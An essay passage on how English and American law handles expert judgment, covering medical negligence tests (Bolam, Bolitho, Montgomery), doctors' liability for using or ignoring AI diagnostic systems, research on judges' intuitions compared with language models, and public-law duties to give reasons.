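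The body of peers can be small. In *De Freitas v O'Brien* (1995), the Court of Appeal accepted the practice of 11 spinal specialists, although well over 1,000 surgeons operated on the spine.

Critics object that the test lets a profession judge itself. If every doctor is slow to adopt a safer method, no patient can win a case over the delay, whereas a driver can't defend himself by showing that many others speed. Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, adds that if custom alone decides what is reasonable, doctors are safe when they keep to the old method but risk a lawsuit when they try a new one, even if it is better on average.

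Defenders of the test reply that judges can't weigh clinical evidence unaided. A judge deciding for herself whether Bolam should have had a relaxant would have had to compare the deaths from the drug with the fractures it prevented, while an injured man sat in her courtroom. Relying on custom also makes decisions more predictable and keeps a judge's own biases out of them. These are good reasons to make judges listen to doctors, but weaker reasons to make them accept the doctors' conclusions without hearing the reasoning.

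### What the peers have to show

In 1984, two-year-old Patrick Bolitho was in hospital with breathing problems. Twice in one afternoon he suddenly struggled to breathe, and each time a nurse called a senior doctor, who didn't come. He seemed to recover, but then his breathing failed, his heart stopped and he suffered severe brain damage, from which he later died. The hospital admitted that a doctor should have come. But only a tube in Patrick's windpipe would have saved him, and the doctor said she would not have inserted one even if she had been there. The family could therefore win their lawsuit only if leaving him without a tube would have been negligent. Several experts said it would have been. Others said he had seemed well between the attacks, and that the procedure is risky and distressing for a small child.

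In *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997), the House of Lords found for the hospital but clarified that a body of opinion is "responsible" only if it has a logical basis, a requirement now called the Bolitho test. In particular, where a decision involves risks and benefits, the experts must have weighed them against each other and reached a conclusion they can defend. The test requires the doctor's peers to give reasons, but the doctor they are defending still doesn't have to. In Patrick's case, the doctor had never seen him during the attacks, so the experts were giving reasons for a decision that nobody had made.

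Berz relates this weighing to a formula that the American judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947. Someone is negligent if she fails to take a precaution when

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it and L the size of the loss. English judges don't apply the formula, but it makes explicit a comparison that they already make. In *Marriott v West Midlands Health Authority* (1999), a man was still unwell a week after a head injury, and his GP left him at home. He probably didn't have a dangerous bleed in his skull, so P was small. But L was enormous, and the burden of sending him back to hospital for a scan was modest. The Court of Appeal upheld a finding of negligence although an expert had defended the GP.

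Such outcomes are unusual. Lord Browne-Wilkinson, who gave the leading speech in *Bolitho*, warned that a judge would very seldom be right to call a competent expert's views unreasonable. Most medical decisions carry risks either way, so a competent expert can nearly always describe a trade-off, and a judge who can't measure the risks has little basis for rejecting it. Hospitals also have good reason to settle when their own expert's argument is weak, which keeps some of the most promising challenges out of court.

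Judges may need a lot of help from experts to find the flaw in a medical decision. Mondaq describes *Hodgson v Hammond* (2025), in which a woman saw her GP with abdominal pain, discharge and irregular bleeding. Her pain had eased after she took antibiotics. He recorded a "resolving pelvic infection" and did not examine her pelvis. She had pelvic inflammatory disease, which went untreated for so long that she developed an abscess and lost a fallopian tube. The GP's expert said that a responsible body of GPs would also have skipped the examination because the infection was resolving. But both experts had agreed that the symptoms of this disease come and go, especially after antibiotics, and that GPs should suspect it readily because the complications are severe. Given that agreement, the judge could see without medical training that an easing of symptoms was a poor reason to think the infection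 was going away.

The judge called the expert's opinion illogical and found for the patient. But she had already found the GP negligent on the Bolam test alone, so the Bolitho argument didn't change the result. This may be common, because a judge who thinks an opinion makes no sense can usually also doubt that many responsible doctors hold it.

Judges can also measure a doctor's decision against guidelines. Berz notes that a doctor who departs from one without explanation risks a finding of negligence. Another test is to compare an expert's claims with what other doctors say about their ordinary work. According to CMS's *A warning to those reporting on diagnostic imaging*, one court rejected evidence that radiologists had to spot a child's hip abnormality only if it bordered on dislocation, citing a radiologist's remark that incidental findings are part of the job.

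### What patients are entitled to hear

Bolam had also complained that nobody warned him. For decades, until *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), courts mostly treated warnings like any other medical decision and asked what responsible doctors would have told the patient.

Nadine Montgomery was a small woman with diabetes, which tends to make babies large. There was a 9–10% chance that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during a vaginal birth. Her obstetrician didn't mention this risk because she thought serious harm to the baby was very unlikely and that women who heard about the risk would ask for a caesarean, which she didn't consider in their interest. The shoulders did get stuck, and the boy was born with cerebral palsy. The Supreme Court ruled for Montgomery. Doctors must now take reasonable care to tell patients about the material risks of a treatment and any reasonable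 alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably think it significant, or if the doctor should realise that this patient would.

An obstetrician knows better than her patient how often a baby's shoulders get stuck during birth. She has no such advantage in judging how much the patient should mind that risk, because that depends on how the patient feels about surgery, pain and a small chance of disaster. The Supreme Court pointed out that doctors who disagree about how much to disclose may differ only in how much they respect their patients' right to decide. If so, a judge can overrule them without questioning their medical skill.

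Deciding which treatments are worth discussing does take medical skill, and in *McCulloch v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023) the Supreme Court left that decision to the profession. Neil McCulloch died after fluid built up around his heart. His widow argued that his cardiologist should have told him about anti-inflammatory drugs. The cardiologist had not thought them appropriate, since McCulloch was not in pain when she saw him and the diagnosis was uncertain. A responsible body of doctors agreed with her, so the Court held that she did not have to mention the drugs. It gave the example of a condition with ten possible treatments, of which the doctor considers only four reasonable. If a responsible body of medical opinion supports her, she has to tell the patient about those four and can leave out the other six.

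The distinction is sensible, but it limits what patients gained from *Montgomery*. Another doctor, supported by an equally responsible body of opinion, might consider all ten treatments reasonable. A patient's options then depend partly on which doctor she sees, and she may never learn that there were others to ask about.

### Must a doctor use a system that beats doctors?

A preference for human judgment can go out of date, just as expert opinion can. Berz cites several tests in which AI systems did better than doctors. In 2020, a Google system for reading mammograms missed fewer cancers and raised fewer false alarms than human experts. More recently, AI models outperformed both expert and non-expert examiners at detecting ovarian cancer on ultrasound. Microsoft's MAI-DxO diagnosed up to 85% of a set of difficult published cases. Experienced physicians were right less than a quarter as often,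 though they had to work without the colleagues and reference books that doctors use for hard cases. In a study of 2,100 written cases, groups of AI systems were more accurate than 85% of the doctors, and mixed groups of doctors and AI systems did best because the two made different mistakes.

Written cases and stored images leave out much of what happens on a ward. Berz also cites research in which models meant for hospitals missed up to two-thirds of critical injuries. Better evidence comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to breast screening with or without AI support. In results published in 2025, screening with AI found 29% more cancers, and radiologists did 44% fewer readings. Radiologists still made the decisions, so the trial doesn't show how well the system would do alone.

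Berz argues that better results than doctors' do not by themselves create a legal duty to use a system or follow its advice. Berz would require a doctor to use a system only if regulators have approved it, a body such as the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) has endorsed it, and doctors know what it is for, what data it was trained on and where it performs badly. Berz calls this last condition pre-deployment transparency. A doctor would have a duty to follow a particular recommendation only if she could also understand in clinical terms why the system made it, which Berz calls post-deployment interpretability. For example, the system might show which part of a scan most influenced the recommendation, or warn that the patient is unlike anyone in its training data.

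She argues that average accuracy can hide serious failures. A system may be more accurate than doctors overall but less accurate for patients with a rare disease or from a minority that its training data left out. If doctors had to follow it regardless, some patients would bear the risks so that others could benefit. This is a reason to ask how the system performs on patients like the one being treated. But doctors can also do worse with some groups, so it is fairer to compare the system's record with a group to doctors' record with the same group.

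Berz also argues, less convincingly, that a system which beats the average doctor may not beat a particular one, so a patient would have to show that it was better than the doctor in question. But by Berz's own account, judges compare a doctor with an ordinary competent member of the profession so that they don't have to assess each doctor's talents. A surgeon can't usually excuse skipping a standard safety check by saying that she is unusually careful.

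Once a system meets Berz's conditions, the doctor is expected to use it and must explain why if she doesn't. She can say that the patient refused or that the case was outside what the system was designed for, but "mere unease" isn't enough. This rule puts intuitive expertise at a disadvantage, since some of the Flemish doctors' gut feelings about sick children were no more than unease, yet they were informative. It would be better to let an uneasy doctor order another test or call a colleague, and to require stronger grounds only if she wants to withhold care that the system recommends.

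### The Legal Statement of 2026

Few disputes over harm from AI have reached the English courts. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce published its view of how existing law applies. Sir Geoffrey Vos, one of the country's most senior judges, chairs the Taskforce, according to Browne Jacobson's *Why professionals who ignore AI risk a negligence claim*. Lavy, Munden and colleagues drafted the Legal Statement, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*. It doesn't bind judges, as Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026) points out, but Legal Futures' *Lawyers “could be negligent” for failing to use AI* reports the Taskforce's claim that English judges have directly adopted its earlier statements on other technologies.

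The Taskforce treats AI as one more professional tool. A doctor can be negligent for using a system she doesn't understand, for failing to check its output, or for not using one at all. The Taskforce's example is a radiologist who doesn't use a system that is extremely good at finding tumours and available at a reasonable cost. According to Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), such a radiologist might fail the Bolitho test if his refusal didn't withstand logical analysis, though Bolam would probably remain central. Berz could agree about this radiologist, but only if a body like NICE had endorsed the system and its makers had disclosed its limits.

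A doctor may also follow a system that turns out to be wrong. Mills & Reeve expect courts to ask whether relying on it was a logical decision that a responsible body of doctors would support. If it was, the claim against the doctor fails. The patient might sue the developer instead, but Clyde & Co explain that the law making producers liable for defective products without proof of fault probably doesn't cover software on its own. The patient may do better suing the hospital, since the Taskforce says a National Health Service trust can't escape liability for a defective diagnostic system by blaming the company that made it.

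Patient Safety Learning reports that the Medical Protection Society, which represents doctors, has warned that doctors could become a "liability sink", facing claims for mistakes made by AI.

### When nobody can say why the system erred

A patient who sues has to prove that someone's carelessness probably caused the harm, which is difficult if nobody can explain what the system did. Berz argues that opacity should not help a defendant who controlled the missing information, and she relies on cases that don't involve computers. In *Keefe v Isle of Man Steam Packet Company* (2010), an employer had not measured noise levels as required, so nobody could prove a worker's exposure. The Court of Appeal judged his side's evidence generously and the employer's critically. But in *Shawe-Lincoln v Neelakandan* (2012), the judge refused to hold a missing call log against the defendant, because there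 had been no duty to keep it.

A court could therefore hold a missing record against a hospital that should have documented an AI system's output and the doctor's response to it. The Taskforce takes a similar view. *You could be liable for not using AI* (Mandagere, 2026) gives the Taskforce's example of a professional who should have recorded a decision about whether an output was reliable.

This principle deals with records that somebody failed to keep. But a hospital might keep every input and output, withhold nothing, and still be unable to explain the result. Mandagere reports that the Taskforce suggests judges might borrow from *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002) in these cases. The workers in *Fairchild* had developed a cancer after breathing asbestos dust at several jobs, and scientists could not tell which exposure had caused it. The House of Lords let them succeed by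 showing that each employer had materially increased the risk. Berz is more cautious because the Supreme Court has kept this exception narrow, and she thinks any broad change would probably need legislation.

When an AI system made the decision, experts can often experiment on it. They can run it again on the same scan, change one detail and see whether the answer changes. Nobody can do that with a doctor, who would remember the patient and know how the case ended. The experiment works only if someone has kept the version of the system that made the decision, and a system that gives varying answers to the same question would have to be run many times. Even so, the experiment could reveal more about the cause of a decision than any amount of questioning in court, though the judge would still have to determine whether the decision was reasonable.

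### A system without peers

The barrister Robert Kellar writes in *Counsel* magazine that the Bolam and Bolitho tests are not easy to apply to advice from a non-human intelligence whose reasons people may not understand. He imagines a system that recommends a combination of cancer drugs which leading oncologists would consider counterintuitive. An oncologist who prescribes it and harms the patient may not find even 11 colleagues who accept the treatment. If she ignores the recommendation, she is legally safe. After *McCulloch* she may not even have to mention it, since she need not tell patients about a treatment that no responsible body of doctors considers reasonable. Kellar suggests letting patients choose between human and machine advice. Berz doubts that it is fair to ask patients to choose between two authorities when they can't assess either.

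Doctors could instead testify that they accept relying on the system for this type of decision. They could satisfy *Bolitho* by comparing its error rate with their own, without claiming to understand the recommendation. Kellar thinks using such a system may come to resemble referring a patient to a specialist, and a GP who sends someone to a cardiologist doesn't have to follow the cardiologist's reasoning.

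When a cardiologist makes a mistake, other cardiologists can say whether a competent one would have avoided it. But a superhuman AI system might miss a tumour that every radiologist in the country would also have missed. By the radiologists' standard, that mistake is excusable, as is any other that a competent doctor could have made, even if the system should easily have done better. A court could compare the system with its rivals, which might have caught the tumour, but rivals that learned from the same records could share its blind spots. If they missed the tumour too, that would be weak evidence that the mistake was unavoidable.

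## Do written opinions capture how judges decide?

Judges who expect a doctor's peers to give logical reasons must also write reasons for their own decisions. When the new governor of a West Indian island asked Lord Mansfield, one of the most admired English judges of the eighteenth century, how to apply the law, Mansfield reportedly told him to decide promptly and never explain himself, because "your decisions may be right, but your reasons are sure to be wrong". WIST (2021), a collection of quotations, traces the story to a book published in 1867, 74 years after Mansfield's death, so he may never have said it.

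The advice was sensible for a governor with good judgment and no legal training, because a bad reason gives the loser something to attack and may commit the governor to bad decisions later. A trained judge should be able to give better reasons, but in 1929 an American judge wrote that he and his colleagues also reached their hardest decisions in a way their opinions did not describe.

### The hunch and the opinion

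In *The Judgment Intuitive*, Hutcheson (1929) admitted that after eleven years as a federal judge in Texas, he decided easy cases by rule of thumb and hard ones by hunch. As a young lawyer, he had believed that judges decided cases by logic. When a judge he respected said he would brood over a difficult case and wait for his hunch, Hutcheson took it for a poor joke. In his own hard cases, he studied all the evidence and arguments, let his imagination work on them, and waited for a feeling about the right result. He looked for a legal category to support the result only after that feeling came. He called the written explanation an "apologia" and insisted that it was separate from the decision.

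One of Hutcheson's examples is a collision between two ships, after which each crew swears that the other was at fault. He would picture the scene repeatedly, with everyone where the testimony put them. Eventually he would have a hunch about a different arrangement and check whether it made sense of the collision. *Skilful legal judgment and varieties of intuition* (Ralli, 2025) treats intuition as a skill that guides the focus of a person's work, which fits this example well. Hutcheson's hunch guided what he tested, and he could have described the test in his opinion.

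His other main example is less reassuring. In a patent case, he had to decide whether a device was a real invention or just a mechanical improvement. He told the lawyers that if the device contained a flash of invention, his mind would "give back an answering flash". His mind did, and he wrote an opinion so persuasive that both sides accepted the result. But persuading them doesn't show that he was right. He had no way to learn from later events whether the device had deserved its patent, so he lacked the feedback that Kahneman and Klein consider necessary for skilled intuition.

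Hutcheson also knew judges who made excellent decisions but wrote dull opinions. Higher courts upheld their rulings, but hardly ever for the reasons the judges had given.

### Situation sense

Karl Llewellyn, an American law professor, argued in *The Common Law Tradition* (1960) that appeal court decisions are more predictable than the written rules could make them. If judges decide by feeling, lawyers should find their decisions hard to predict. Llewellyn didn't think the rules settled difficult appeals, and he had listed many accepted principles for reading statutes alongside equally accepted ones that point the other way. Yet in an earlier book, quoted by Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues in *“Ideology” or “Situation Sense”?* (2016), he called the outcomes of legal disputes "predictable to a truly amazing degree".

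Llewellyn's explanation was situation sense, a trained judge's grasp of what kind of case is before the court and what it calls for. Judges and lawyers acquire it through the same training and experience, so they tend to see a dispute as the same type of case. He still thought legal argument mattered, because a good argument gets other judges to see the situation the same way.

Kahan and colleagues invented a case that shows how this might work. A statute forbids "littering, disposing, or depositing any form of garbage, refuse, junk, or other debris" in a wildlife preserve. Some people leave 400 reusable ten-gallon water containers in a desert preserve, intending to return to refill them. The judge has to decide whether they deposited junk or debris. A dictionary won't help her much, since an unattended plastic container in a nature reserve could fit either word.

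On Llewellyn's account, the judge would first see what kind of event this is. The people who left the containers want them to stay usable, whereas people who dump rubbish want to get rid of it and leave the cleaning up to someone else. If she sees the case as one about stored equipment, it matters to her that the containers are reusable and that someone will return for them, but not who will drink the water. She has most of her answer before she cites any doctrine. She can then write that a general word at the end of a list takes its meaning from the specific words before it, so "other debris" covers only things like garbage. If she had seen the case as one about a spoiled wilderness, she could have cited the equally respectable principle that courts should read a statute in light of its purpose, and neither principle explains why she would choose it over the other.

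A similar case reached a federal appeals court in *United States v. Millis* (2010). A volunteer had left bottles of drinking water for migrants in an Arizona wildlife refuge. The court overturned his conviction by two votes to one, because it was unclear whether "garbage" included full bottles of water and courts resolve such doubts in the defendant's favour. Two lower judges had already ruled against him, so if all five judges had situation sense, it still left them divided, with three thinking he should lose.

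### Who divided over the water

Many Americans would suspect politics explains such a split. Researchers have found that judges' rulings correlate with the party of the president who appointed them. But people tend to settle or drop disputes when they can predict the result, so the cases that reach a judgment are unusually likely to be ones on which judges can reasonably disagree. Researchers also usually label a ruling liberal or conservative by who won, which doesn't separate political loyalty from legitimate disagreement about a law's purpose.

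Kahan and colleagues avoided these problems with an experiment. They gave the water case to 253 state judges, 217 lawyers, 284 law students and 800 members of the public. Half of each group read that aid workers had left the water for migrants entering the country illegally. The other half read that it was for construction workers building a border fence. The researchers meant this difference to stir political feelings without affecting the legal question.

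In a second problem, a police officer had leaked confidential information to a family planning centre, and participants had to decide whether he could defend himself by saying he didn't know it was illegal. The centre either provided information about abortion services or counselled women on alternatives to abortion.

The researchers also asked everyone about their values. Among members of the public who favoured social hierarchy and individual responsibility, 77% found a violation when the water was for migrants and 41% when it was for the builders. Among those who favoured equality and collective responsibility, the figures were 52% and 74%. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more likely people were to find a violation when that result suited their values, with 95% margins of error.

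| Group | Water containers | Leaked information | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 29 ± 9 | 16 ± 9 | 22 ± 6 |
| Law students | 8 ± 20 | 15 ± 18 | 12 ± 14 |
| Lawyers | −1 ± 22 | 5 ± 19 | 2 ± 14 |
| Judges | −6 ± 20 | −5 ± 14 | −5 ± 12 |

Kahan and colleagues attribute the judges' result to professional judgment, after considering other explanations. The judges divided along cultural lines about the dangers of climate change and legal marijuana, which counts against the idea that they are less partisan than other people in general. Lawyers who had never been judges did about as well, so experience on the bench does not seem to explain the result either. Law students fell between the lawyers and the public, although that estimate is too imprecise to carry much weight. The researchers conclude that legal training and experience direct people's attention to the legally relevant facts, much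 as a doctor learns which symptoms to notice.

The experiment is good evidence that judges are less partisan than the public on such questions, though it can't rule out a small bias, since the margin of error for judges extends to about seven points. It is weaker evidence for a tacit skill, because most judges and lawyers ruled against the police officer, and any of them could have cited the maxim that ignorance of the law is no excuse. The water case supports Llewellyn better. Most judges and lawyers found no violation in either version, although no equally familiar maxim settles the question. But the participants only chose outcomes, so we don't know whether the reasons they would have written were their actual reasons.

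Even a faithful opinion may not convince people who lack legal training. In an earlier experiment that the Cultural Cognition Project describes, 200 members of the public watched a video of a protest. Half believed that the protesters opposed abortion, and half that they opposed the ban on openly gay soldiers. People with the same values disagreed about whether the protesters had blocked and threatened pedestrians, depending on which protest they thought they were watching. A judge who accurately described that video in an opinion would seem biased to many readers. Kahan and colleagues think judges may be good at deciding neutrally but not at showing the public that they have done so.

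### Where judges' intuitions mislead them

Chris Guthrie, Jeffrey Rachlinski and Andrew Wistrich have spent years testing judges for common errors of intuition. They gave about 250 state judges three questions whose obvious answers are wrong, including the bat-and-ball problem. The judges got 1.23 right on average, which means they missed more than half, though they did better than the general public, which averages about 0.65 according to Kahan and colleagues.

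In a 2001 experiment, the same three researchers asked federal magistrate judges how much they would award a man badly injured by a truck. Some judges first had to rule on a request to dismiss the case because it was worth less than $75,000, the minimum for a federal court. The request was hopeless, given his injuries. Yet the judges who had considered it awarded $882,000 on average, compared with $1,249,000 for the others. The $75,000 figure had apparently lowered their estimates. A judge explaining her award would write about medical bills, lost wages and pain, but not the $75,000, because she wouldn't know it had affected her.

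These results are compatible with those of Kahan and colleagues. Lawyers practise picking out relevant facts from their first week of law school, and teachers, opponents and appeal courts correct their mistakes, but no one can tell a judge the correct compensation for someone's pain. Judges seem to have the same uneven skill that Kahneman and Klein found in other professions.

Sympathy is harder to classify as an error. In experiments that Wistrich, Rachlinski and Guthrie published in 2015, judges were more willing to accept a medical marijuana defence from an accountant with three children than from an unemployed 19-year-old on probation for beating his ex-girlfriend. Bankruptcy judges were more lenient towards a student who had run up debts caring for her sick mother than towards one whose debts came from a spring break trip. The researchers took these results as evidence that judges follow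 their feelings.

Kahan and colleagues object that the law made some of these differences relevant. The marijuana statute required a serious or debilitating condition, and the accountant had severe pain from bone cancer, while the younger man had occasional mild seizures. The bankruptcy judges had to decide whether the student had intended to defraud the credit card company, and her purchases are some evidence of her intent. The objection is strong, at least for these two cases, because an honest opinion could have mentioned the facts that apparently moved the judges.

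### Is a sound justification enough?

Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn tested whether sympathy for a defendant affected judges' decisions in a case where it should have made no legal difference. They gave American federal judges just under an hour to decide an appeal in an international war crimes case. Some judges read about a more sympathetic defendant than others did, and the precedents also varied. The defendant's character affected the judges' decisions, but the precedents had no detectable effect. In their written reasons, the judges discussed law and policy but not his character.

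In *The Judicial Decision* (1961), the philosopher Richard Wasserstrom distinguished how a judge arrives at a conclusion from how the judge justifies it. A chemist may get an idea from a dream, and other chemists will accept it if the experiments work. Likewise, an appeal court can check whether a ruling follows from the law and the evidence without knowing what went through the judge's mind. The losing party is entitled to a lawful result, and later courts need a reason they can apply, but neither needs to know how the judge reached the decision.

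This is persuasive when the law supports only one result. But in the water case, a competent judge could write a respectable opinion either way. If she disliked migrants, she could rule against the aid workers by citing the statute's purpose and, a year later, in favour of the builders by citing its wording. Each opinion might survive an appeal, and only someone who compared the two would notice the problem. Writing an opinion is a weaker test than a chemist's experiment, which can fail, because a judge with two opposing principles to choose from can nearly always find one that fits.

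In *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, Afrouzi argues that a sound justification doesn't make a ruling valid unless the ruling is based on it. An AI system that merely predicts what a good judge would decide can't meet this requirement, he says, because its predictions come from correlations in legal texts. A judge's hunch can still meet it. Hutcheson's feeling about a collision, for example, could have been a response to the same facts he later cited, even if he hadn't yet listed them.

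Researchers can check judges' reasons much as experts can check an AI system's, by changing one detail of the case. If a judge's reasons are faithful and don't mention the defendant's character, changing his character should not change her ruling. Kahan and colleagues ran roughly this test on groups of judges, who passed it, but Spamann and Klöhn's judges failed. The results may differ because Kahan and colleagues looked for reactions that divide people by their values, whereas Spamann and Klöhn's case involved an unrepentant war criminal, whom almost everyone dislikes.

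### A language model as the judge

Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, repeated the war crimes experiment with GPT-4o and compared its decisions with those of 31 federal judges. GPT-4o followed precedent closely and was unaffected by how sympathetic the defendant seemed, the opposite of what the judges had done. Law students in the same experiment had behaved much like GPT-4o. Posner and Saran called the model a "formalist judge" and tried various prompts to make it decide more like the judges, but none worked.

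University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* summarises an April 2026 lecture in which Eric Posner described further results. In a case about which state's or country's law applied, judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong, while the AI models applied the rules consistently and made no mistakes. Posner thinks this strength may also be a weakness, and asked his audience whether they would want law students as judges.

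If experience makes judges more lenient toward likeable defendants, it doesn't necessarily make them better judges. Llewellyn's situation sense was a grasp of types of dispute, such as storing equipment or dumping waste, not sympathy for a particular defendant. So the fact that the defendant's character didn't affect GPT-4o's decisions doesn't show that it lacks situation sense. A better test would be a case like the water containers, where the wording leaves the answer open but experienced lawyers still mostly agree.

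*Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compares the sentences chosen by models and judges. Sentencing usually leaves judges more discretion than deciding which law applies. Each model's sentences were closer to the judges' average than the judges' own sentences were. The researchers use the average as a modest standard of accuracy, since nobody knows the correct sentence. Averaging removes the differences between strict and lenient judges, just as Goldberg's formulas removed his clinicians' inconsistency. But if most judges punish some crime too harshly, a model that matches their average will too.

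Posner sees a deeper problem in the models' training, which includes what he calls the "official story" of the law, the formal reasoning in published opinions, but not the motives and pressures behind it. He also doubts that the reasons a model gives are the ones that produced its decision. A model might still learn more than judges say about their reasoning, because opinions also record the facts of each case and who won. GPT-4o did something similar with tutors' replies, finding patterns that the tutors had not emphasised in interviews. But a judge chooses which facts to include in an opinion, and if a defendant's remorse influenced her when the law required her to ignore it, she has good reason to leave it out.

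## How much explanation does public law demand of experts?

Judges also decide how much explanation other officials owe under public law, the rules that govern how ministers, councils, regulators and other public bodies use their powers. Someone who objects to a decision can ask for judicial review, in which a court checks whether the decision was lawful, not whether it was the best one. Reasons make that check much easier, but English judges have never required them from every public body. Where judges in England and elsewhere do require reasons, the reasons need only be adequate.

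### A prison term and a research rating

English judges must sentence murderers to life imprisonment, though most murderers are eventually released. In the early 1990s, the Home Secretary decided the minimum term each had to serve for punishment and deterrence, after private advice from the trial judge and the Lord Chief Justice. The four prisoners in *R v Secretary of State for the Home Department, ex p. Doody* (1993) could work out roughly how long their minimum terms were, from 11 years to as many as 20, but nobody had told them the reasons.

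The Home Secretary's lawyer argued that a prisoner knows the facts of his own crime and can deduce the reasons from them. Lord Mustill replied that the Home Secretary often chose a different period from the one the judges advised, so the facts clearly didn't determine the period. He described the prisoner's position with the words "The distant oracle has spoken, and that is that." He thought it unfair to deny murderers an explanation that other prisoners routinely received. Without one, they also couldn't tell whether the Home Secretary had made an error that a court could correct. But he imposed only a modest duty. Prisoners were entitled to the gist of the judges' advice and the Home Secretary's own reasons, and they couldn't win a case just by showing that the two disagreed.

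Five weeks later, the High Court decided *R v Higher Education Funding Council, ex parte Institute of Dental Surgery* (1993). A panel of specialists had rated the Institute's research at level 2 on a five-point scale, which reduced the government funding it could expect. The Funding Council refused to say why. It argued that the panel's view was collective from the start, so nobody could break it down into individual reasons, and that explaining it would undermine peer review.

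According to *Judgement day for dentistry experts* (Evans, 1995), the judges said it would take much more to persuade them that distinguished academics "cannot assign reasons for their own judgement". They also criticised the panel for not agreeing on criteria, which would have given its members something to report. Evans thought that academics might now have to explain themselves, even though the Institute had lost.

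Oxford University Press's *Chapter 6 Notes on key cases* explains the distinction that decided the case. Some decisions call for reasons because of their nature and their effect on people, while others do so only if something about the particular decision looks wrong. The court didn't think the rating was strange enough to require reasons. In an earlier case, the decision was strange enough. A board found that a prison officer had been unfairly dismissed but awarded him less than half of what an employment tribunal would have given him, and the Court of Appeal held that the board had to give reasons.

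Anyone can see that an award of half the usual compensation needs explaining, but only a dental researcher can tell whether a rating of 2 for dental research does, and the best-informed dental researchers may be on the panel. The test therefore protects experts most when outsiders are least able to check their work. In the Institute's case, the court gave a better argument for not requiring the panel to give reasons. A single set of reasons for a group's decision can be artificial, because five people may agree on a 2 for five different reasons.

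Expertise does not always excuse a decision-maker from giving reasons, however. In *R (Wooder) v Feggetter* (2002), a patient refused an antipsychotic drug, and doctors could give it to him against his will only if a second doctor agreed. The Court of Appeal held that the second doctor owed him reasons, unless disclosing them was likely to seriously harm his health. A psychiatrist's judgment is probably no easier to put into words than a panel's view of dental research, but the patient had far more at stake. Judges have no formula for deciding when the stakes are high enough to require reasons, and Lord Mustill called deciding what fairness requires "essentially an intuitive judgment".

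### When reasons are good enough

Mrs Porter, a Gypsy aged 62 and in poor health, lived without planning permission in a mobile home on protected land outside London. A planning inspector allowed her to stay. He accepted that the home harmed the environment, but found that her illness, her fear of permanent housing and the lack of another site were "very special circumstances" that outweighed the harm. The Court of Appeal wanted "a much fuller analysis", but the House of Lords disagreed in *South Bucks v Porter* (2004).

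Lord Brown's summary of the law is still standard. Reasons must be intelligible and adequate. They must let the reader understand why the decision-maker decided as he did and what he concluded on the main disputed issues, but they can be brief and can ignore minor points. A court will intervene only if a gap in the reasons has seriously harmed the complainant's interests.

The inspector never said how he had weighed a sick woman's hardship against damage to the countryside. Lord Brown called this a value judgment and accepted that others might have decided differently, but said there was "no mystery as to what moved the inspector". He seems right not to have required a fuller explanation. Applying a rule for weighing hardship would itself have required judgment, and the council already knew enough to challenge any mistake about her health or the available sites.

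The councillors in *Dover District Council v CPRE Kent* (2017) explained too little even by this standard. A developer wanted to build 521 homes in a protected valley. In a report of about 135 pages, the council's planning officers recommended cutting the number to 365 by leaving out the area where the damage would be worst. The councillors approved all 521. The minutes recorded a belief that "effective screening" could minimise the harm, but the officers had advised that screening would be largely ineffective. The Supreme Court upheld a decision to quash the permission.

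If the councillors had followed the officers' advice, they might not have needed to give reasons of their own, because the report already gave them. Since they rejected part of the advice, they normally had to explain only where they differed, like the doctors at Cook County Hospital who departed from the chest-pain rule. This works only if there is a sound written recommendation.

In an earlier planning case, an appeal judge worried that duties like this would discourage volunteers from joining councils. The Supreme Court answered that councillors need rational grounds anyway, and that the only issue is when they must disclose them. Their reasons for rejecting officers' advice must be "capable of articulation, and open to public scrutiny". That assumes people can state any good ground they have, which nurses and chess masters often can't. But the demand is fair for councillors, who have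 little opportunity to develop an intuition for how 521 houses will change the look of a valley.

### American agencies must rely on their own reasons

In *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), managers of a utility company had bought its shares during a reorganisation, and the Securities and Exchange Commission refused to let them benefit like other shareholders. The Commission said that earlier court decisions required this, but the US Supreme Court held that they didn't. The Commission might have justified its decision better by drawing on its experience of reorganisations, but it hadn't relied on that experience, so the Court sent the case back. The Commission then reached the same result and cited its experience, and the Court upheld it in 1947. Justice Jackson dissented, objecting that further explanation had made the matter harder to understand.

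Under the American rule in *Chenery*, an agency's lawyers can't defend its decision with a reason they thought of later, whereas in a negligence case other doctors can defend a colleague with reasons she never considered. The *Chenery* rule gives agencies an incentive to record their actual reasons, but an official can still record false ones. In 2019, the Supreme Court rejected the Secretary of Commerce's explanation that he was adding a citizenship question to the census to help enforce voting rights law. The evidence showed that he had decided he wanted the question before looking for a reason. Such findings are rare, because judges are reluctant to investigate what officials were thinking.

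*Baltimore Gas & Electric v. NRDC*, decided in June 1983, shows how much judges will accept from technical experts. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had told its licensing boards to assume that permanently stored nuclear waste would release no significant radiation, though nobody could be sure of that. The Supreme Court upheld the assumption and said that judges should be at their most deferential when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science.

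*Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm*, decided less than three weeks later, concerned a rule requiring new cars to have either airbags or automatic seat belts. The road safety regulator had dropped the rule because manufacturers planned to fit belts that people could easily detach. The Court ruled against the regulator, which had not explained why it didn't simply require airbags. The justices accepted that agencies must often use judgment when the data don't settle a question, but said an agency can't justify a decision merely by citing "substantial uncertainty".

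The cases are consistent. The nuclear regulator had described the uncertainty and explained why it thought its assumption was reasonable, and the judges didn't try to redo the science. The road safety regulator had ignored an obvious alternative, and anyone could see that without knowing how an airbag works.

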